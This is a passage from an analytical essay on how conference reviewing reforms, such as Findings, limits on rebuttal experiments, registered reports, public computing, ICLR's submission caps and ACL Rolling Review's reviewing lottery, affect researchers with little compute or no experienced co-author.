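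Reviewers who are required to join discussions can also do so without engaging with the arguments. NeurIPS noticed in 2025 that some reviewers raised their scores just to end an exchange with authors, then stayed silent or remained critical in the private discussion with the area chair. NeurIPS attributes this to fatigue, as authors argue with reviewers at increasing length.

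## Which changes to venues and computing access would reduce exclusion?

Published models and shared computing would probably help small groups most, because they make experiments cheaper whatever reviewers ask for. Limiting new experiments in the rebuttal has little downside and removes one advantage of rich laboratories. ICLR and ACL introduced submission limits in 2026 to save reviewers' time, but these could keep out newcomers who have no experienced co-author. No trial has measured how any of these changes affects groups with little compute.

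| Change | Who gains most | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tracks and awards | People who study efficiency | The work may lose standing |
| Limits on new experiments in the rebuttal | Groups with few chips | Some doubts about papers remain unsettled |
| Approval of a study plan before results exist | Groups about to start an expensive study | A second round of reviewing |
| Public computing | Groups that write good proposals | Public money |
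| Published models and checkpoints | People who adapt or analyse models | Little, once somebody has trained the models |
| Limits on submissions | Reviewers, and authors whose papers stay in | Newcomers may not get a review |

### Separate places for low-compute work

The efficiency track at EMNLP 2022 was only a subject heading, "Efficient Methods for NLP", in the main conference's list of topics, so its papers went through the same selection as all the others. NAACL's *Call for Main Conference Papers* had already included the heading earlier that year. ACL's *2022Q3 Reports* (2022) lists an industry track and a compulsory limitations section among the innovations of EMNLP 2022, but not the efficiency heading.

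ACL Rolling Review still offers the heading and uses it to match papers with area chairs and reviewers. This takes almost no effort and helps authors who study efficiency, but it doesn't help groups that use small models only because they have no access to larger ones.

SustaiNLP's *Second CFP* (2022) announced the third workshop on simple and efficient language processing, a separate venue alongside the same conference. Reviewers at such a workshop are unlikely to object to a small model, but employers usually value a workshop paper less than a main conference paper.

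Findings, the conference's companion publication, is between the two. ACL proposed it in *Short-Term Reform Proposals for ACL Reviewing* to publish a larger number of sound papers while keeping the main conference selective enough to preserve its prestige. Under *Main Conference Papers*, ACL's call for 2027, the organisers automatically consider papers for Findings if they don't select them for the main conference.

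Findings seems to get low-compute work published, but at a lower rank than the main conference. At ACL 2023, 59% of the accepted papers in the three low-compute tracks went to Findings, compared with 43% of those on large language models. Without Findings, authors in those three tracks would have had far fewer papers accepted, unless the main conference had grown.

A separate venue can also gain standing over time. EMNLP began in the 1990s because ACL's reviewers were rejecting new work on statistical methods, and it is now one of the field's leading conferences. LREC, a conference on language resources and evaluation, has a more disputed reputation. In the comments on Reiter's *What is the purpose of ACL conferences?*, one reader praises LREC as a home for innovative papers that ACL conferences would not take, and another replies that most LREC papers are less rigorous. Two cases are limited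 evidence, but they suggest that separation raises the standing of a kind of work when the new venue attracts its best papers, and lowers it when the venue mostly receives papers rejected elsewhere.

Teams with industry members won most of the main awards at CVPR 2026, which prompted a call for separate awards for academic papers. These would cost little and could make a few small groups much better known. But only accepted papers can win, so the awards would not help researchers whose papers reviewers had rejected.

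The organisers would also have to define "academic". A doctoral student may do the winning work during an internship at NVIDIA, and some universities have far more chips than others. An award for the best result within a fixed compute budget would fit the purpose better, and CVPR already offers efficiency awards to authors who report their compute. The undergraduates who won a main award probably gained more reputation from winning in open competition with Google DeepMind than they would have from a prize reserved for universities.

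### Fewer new experiments after submission

A conference can reduce the pressure to run costly experiments by refusing to consider them. ACL Rolling Review's policy falls between CoRL's complete ban on new results and the looser rules of the large conferences. Its author guidelines allow new results in a response only if they directly answer a reviewer's question and are minor additions, such as an ablation, a different setting or another baseline. Authors may not present results that would take substantial extra work, such as those from an improved model.

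Like CoRL's ban, ARR's rule stops well-equipped groups from volunteering large experiments, but it would still let the authors in the optimiser example run the overnight search that settles a doubt about their baseline. It shares a weakness with ICLR's rule, though, because even a minor experiment can take a lot of compute. For a group that trains 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, one more ablation can take over 4,000 GPU-hours.

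The limit also only postpones some requests. Authors who resubmit a paper to ARR must respond to every weakness and suggestion in the earlier reviews, by describing a revision or explaining why they disagree, and they risk a desk rejection if they ignore relevant feedback. A small group can argue that its claim doesn't need the larger experiment, but a group with more chips can run it between rounds instead.

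Ehud Reiter, who co-edits an ACL journal, would go further and abolish rebuttals or allow only one very short response. The NeurIPS 2021 experiment gives this some support, since discussion with authors hardly brought the two committees' scores closer together. But without rebuttals, authors could not correct a reviewer who had misread the paper.

### Approving the plan before the results

Venues could also have authors and reviewers debate the experiments before anyone runs them. Authors submit a research question, a method and a plan for analysing the results. If the reviewers approve this proposal, the venue promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the authors carry out the proposal properly. Psychology journals have used this format, called the registered report, for more than a decade. Machine learning researchers have tried it mainly in workshops.

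A group with a fixed budget could gain a lot from this. The inventors of the optimiser might propose to test it at 150 million parameters, which would leave 300 GPU-hours unused. Reviewers could ask them to use those hours to test models with 300 and 600 million parameters, or to narrow the question. Once the plan was approved, nobody could respond to unconvincing results by demanding a test at 7 billion parameters. The inventors would also know before running the experiments that a negative result was publishable.

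The format suits some research badly. Many machine learning methods come out of weeks of trial and error that authors can't plan in detail. Reviewers would also learn of an idea before its inventors had tested it, and a reviewer with 400 GPUs could test it first. Some authors might secretly run the experiments and then submit a "plan" they already knew would work, which would be easier for authors with spare chips.

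Two rounds of review would also be slow. NeurIPS takes twenty weeks to reach one decision, so two rounds would take forty weeks, longer than the seven months that Chen and colleagues give as the life cycle of much AI research. ARR would be more practical for a trial because it has run on ten-week cycles since 2025. Reviewers would still have to review each paper twice, but the second review could be short if they checked only whether the authors had followed their plan.

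### Raffel's three venues

In *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era* (2026), machine learning researcher Colin Raffel proposes more radical changes. He is worried about AI-written papers rather than compute. He found that a coding agent could produce a plausible workshop submission after a few hours on a GPU node. He offers three ideas and considers the first the most ridiculous.

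**A print-only journal** would accept only handwritten submissions, including the diagrams. Copying out a machine-written paper by hand would be possible but tedious. The handwriting requirement would not disadvantage a group with four GPUs, but reviewers could still ask for the same experiments as now.

**A fully automatic journal** would use AI systems to review each paper and decide within minutes, for a modest fee. Raffel thinks acceptance would show only that a paper met the most basic requirements. Earlier, Liang and colleagues found that requests for tests on more datasets appeared about twice as often in GPT-4's reviews as in human reviews. The same tendency in an automatic journal would burden every author, but the organisers could correct it for everyone by changing one set of instructions, a control that conferences don't have over 20,000 volunteers.

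**A retrospective conference** would take no submissions. Its committee would invite people who had published influential work in the past year or so to give talks, so no reviewers would ask authors for experiments. Judging papers by their influence would not necessarily exclude low-compute work, since more than 70% of the most-cited language technology papers came from outside the fifth with the most computing capability.

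This last idea is weak because it relies on nominations. Committee members can nominate only work they have noticed, and the WSDM trial showed how much a famous name or employer can help when reviewers see it. Raffel also assumes that a year is long enough to judge a paper's likely impact. Reiter points out that none of the papers that won ACL's Test-of-Time award, which honours work from 10 and 25 years earlier, had won a best paper award when they were new. One of the 2026 winners was by a master's student and was published in a student workshop.

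Reiter reaches the opposite conclusion to Raffel and would accept more papers. He suggests merging Findings with the main conference and using two reviewers per paper instead of three. He argues that if a conference exists to publish unusual ideas, it should accept many papers and tolerate some bad ones. This would make outcomes much more predictable for small groups. If the acceptance rate were 50% instead of 25%, a group that submits two papers a year would have a 25% chance of getting none accepted, down from 56%.

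Each acceptance would also be worth less, which Reiter welcomes because people who mainly want prestigious publications might go elsewhere. It's less clear that small groups should welcome it, because if employers stopped trusting a list of conference papers, they might look more closely at where an applicant had studied.

### Cheaper experiments

Unlike the changes discussed so far, public computing programmes make experiments cheaper. The US National Science Foundation started a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024. Researchers apply with a proposal and can receive time on machines that federal agencies and companies contribute.

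Access to public machines can depend on peer review. Applicants to Britain's AI Research Resource review one another's proposals, a form of reciprocal reviewing, under the government's *distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance*, which forbids them to use generative AI for the task. Because this review takes time, a group that has to apply will rarely get chips within a one-week rebuttal period.

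A conference could instead reserve public computing time in advance for experiments that an area chair considers necessary. NeurIPS 2025 had 21,575 submissions and therefore at least 65,000 reviews. The lower estimate from the 2021 survey is that 3% of reviews contain a costly request. If that rate applied and a third of those requests were justified, about 650 experiments would qualify. The table shows how much computing time and money they would require if all were the same size and a GPU-hour cost $2.

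| Each experiment | Total GPU-hours | Total cost | Time on a cluster of 5,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser comparison at 300 and 600 million parameters (300 GPU-hours) | 195,000 | $390,000 | 39 hours |
| Twelve training runs at 7 billion parameters (49,000 GPU-hours) | 32 million | $64 million | 38 weeks |

A large conference with a public partner seems able to afford a reserve for medium-sized experiments, but probably not for the largest ones. Area chairs would have to refuse requests for those or ask the authors to narrow their claims. The reserve might encourage reviewers to ask for more, since the authors would no longer bear the cost. A sensible condition would be that reviewers name the claim at stake, as ARR requires.

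Published models can save far more compute than any programme is likely to give away. When a laboratory publishes a model's parameters, everyone else can fine-tune the model, as many academics already do. In the earlier example, fine-tuning took about seven GPU-hours instead of 49,000.

Some developers, including those of the Pythia models, also publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points during training. With a checkpoint and the original data, a group can repeat only the part of training that it wants to study. Repeating the last tenth of a 7-billion-parameter run takes about 410 GPU-hours. On four GPUs, that is a little over four days, compared with six weeks for the full run. If developers trained the same small model several times with different random seeds and published each version, reviewers could ask for results across seeds without asking anyone to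 train a model.

Checkpoints are much less useful for testing a new way to train from the start. A published, well-tuned AdamW run on the same data would save the optimiser's inventors from running the baseline, but they would still have to do their own run at 7 billion parameters, which would take six weeks on four GPUs. Small groups also still depend on what others choose to publish, so they can study existing designs more easily than propose new ones.

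### ICLR's limits on submissions

In 2026, conferences moved to limit the number of papers because they had too few experienced reviewers. For its 2027 conference, ICLR capped each author at 20 submissions, of which at most one could have no author qualified to review. These "no-reviewer" papers come mainly from people who have never published at a major conference on AI or a neighbouring field.

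ICLR based the second limit on data from its 2026 conference. About 20% of submissions had no author among the reviewers. About 40% of these had an author with more than one such paper. ICLR desk-rejected a quarter of the papers with no reviewing author and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee.

Even so, if ICLR desk-rejected few other submissions, about one in twelve of the papers it accepted were no-reviewer papers. That would be roughly 460 papers, or about 15% of the no-reviewer papers that got a full review. The organisers call many of the no-reviewer papers excellent.

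The limit could not have saved reviewers much work in 2026. Of the 19,797 submissions, about 1,600 were no-reviewer papers with an author who had submitted several of them. Each author could have kept one, so the rule would have cut submissions by less than 8%. The organisers expected such papers to be much more common for 2027. Even with the limits, ICLR reviewed more than twice as many papers for 2027 as the year before.

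The 20-paper limit affects even fewer people. Under 0.2% of authors exceeded it in 2026, and none of them had more than 20 papers accepted. ICLR's organisers doubt that anyone can contribute meaningfully to 20 papers, but they feared that a stricter limit at short notice would hurt junior researchers, who can't always control which papers their supervisor joins.

The organisers acknowledge that some researchers may lose from the new rules, such as an established researcher from another discipline who has no publications at the conferences that count, or a junior researcher with several good papers to resubmit after careless reviews elsewhere. They also recognise that qualified reviewers now have a reason to offer "gift authorships", adding their names to papers they did not work on. They think the burden on everyone else under the old rules outweighs these drawbacks, and they expect first-time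 authors to benefit from fairer reviewing too. That is plausible, but they have no results yet to support it.

### ACL's lottery

ACL Rolling Review, ACL's reviewing service, was short of reviewers by May 2026. Between January and May, submissions rose by 62%, from 10,518 to 17,087, while the number of reviewers rose by 23% and the number of qualified area chairs hardly changed. In June, the service blamed the shortage on a "luxury problem" of too many good-faith papers and asked authors with several submissions to review more.

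ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026), announced in September, sets stricter rules. They apply from the October 2026 cycle, which serves NAACL 2027 and COLING 2027.

- To be sure of a review, a submission needs a "service contributor", a qualified person who agrees to serve as a reviewer or chair.
- One person can do this for at most two submissions, which means up to ten reviews or sixteen meta-reviews.
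- The contributor doesn't have to be an author, but must know the paper and vouch that it is ready for a top conference.
- Submissions without a contributor enter a lottery for any spare reviewing capacity. ARR desk-rejects those that lose.
- Nobody can be an author of more than 20 submissions per cycle, or a first or joint first author of more than five.

A contributor who has an emergency must find a qualified replacement, or ARR desk-rejects every submission that the person serves or has co-authored. A newcomer who persuades a stranger to act as contributor therefore depends on that stranger to finish the work, and the stranger risks their own papers.

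The limit of two submissions per person stops large laboratories from naming the same senior researcher for all their papers. A laboratory with 20 submissions needs ten qualified people to be sure that every paper gets reviewed. Most large laboratories can find that many, but an isolated student may not be able to find anyone who qualifies.

ARR considered giving newcomers one free submission, much as ICLR does, but decided it could not sustain this. In May, 38% of submissions came from authors who did no reviewing, and most of those authors had submitted only one paper. A limit of one free submission each would therefore have excluded few of those papers.

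### How relief for reviewers shuts out newcomers

The lottery exposes a trade-off that other conferences leave hidden. If 62% of submissions have a contributor, every paper needs three reviews and nobody else volunteers, a newcomer's chance of getting any review depends on how many reviews each contributor does.

| Reviews that contributors write per paper they support | Chance that a paper in the lottery gets reviewed |
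|---|---|
| 3 | 0% |
| 4 | 54% |
| 5 | 100% |

If contributors write only the three reviews that their own paper needs, none are left for other papers. An earlier ACL Rolling Review rule, *Changes to reviewing workload requirement starting from February cycle*, required at least four per paper. If contributors wrote four, almost half of the papers in the lottery would be rejected unread. The actual chances may be better, because volunteers add capacity and some newcomers will find a contributor.

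The two systems suit different newcomers. If someone has one paper and no qualified co-author, ICLR will consider it, while ARR's lottery gives it a 54% chance of being reviewed. Someone with three such papers can send only one to ICLR but could enter all three in ARR's lottery, with about a 90% chance that at least one gets reviewed.

The lottery also makes requests for costly experiments more harmful. ACL Rolling Review (ARR) requires authors who resubmit a paper to bring a contributor or enter the lottery again. A newcomer might win the first draw, receive a request for a larger experiment, spend two months on it and then lose the second draw. With a 54% chance of winning each draw, only about 30% of papers would get reviews both times. ARR could prevent this by guaranteeing a second review to any paper whose reviewers asked for revisions.

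Nobody has measured whether authors without a qualified colleague also have less compute. They probably do, since most groups with hundreds of chips include people with several publications. If so, submission limits mostly affect people already disadvantaged by reviewers' requests for larger experiments.

To soften the effect, ARR broadened its criteria for reviewers in August 2026, and it lets people with an excellent reviewing record but too few publications apply for individual approval. It also plans to match newcomers with mentors and to certify people who have gained experience helping other reviewers. These measures are better than a free submission in one respect, because each newcomer who qualifies adds to the number of reviewers. But the lottery began immediately, and these measures will take time to help.

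Newcomers would also be at risk if venues did nothing about a shortage of reviewers. *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (Turner, 2026) describes a journal that turned down a paper unread because it had more submissions than it could review. An open lottery at least gives every paper in it the same chance, whereas an editor who has to choose quickly may go by the authors' names.

ARR now also has a fairer filter, based on the paper rather than its authors. Two chairs can together desk-reject a submission that is clearly not ready for a top conference. If they used this mainly on papers without a contributor before the draw, the remaining newcomers would have better odds. Removing a third of the lottery papers would raise a 54% chance to about 82%. But the chairs would have to read some 2,000 weak papers, and many of them already find their workload too heavy.
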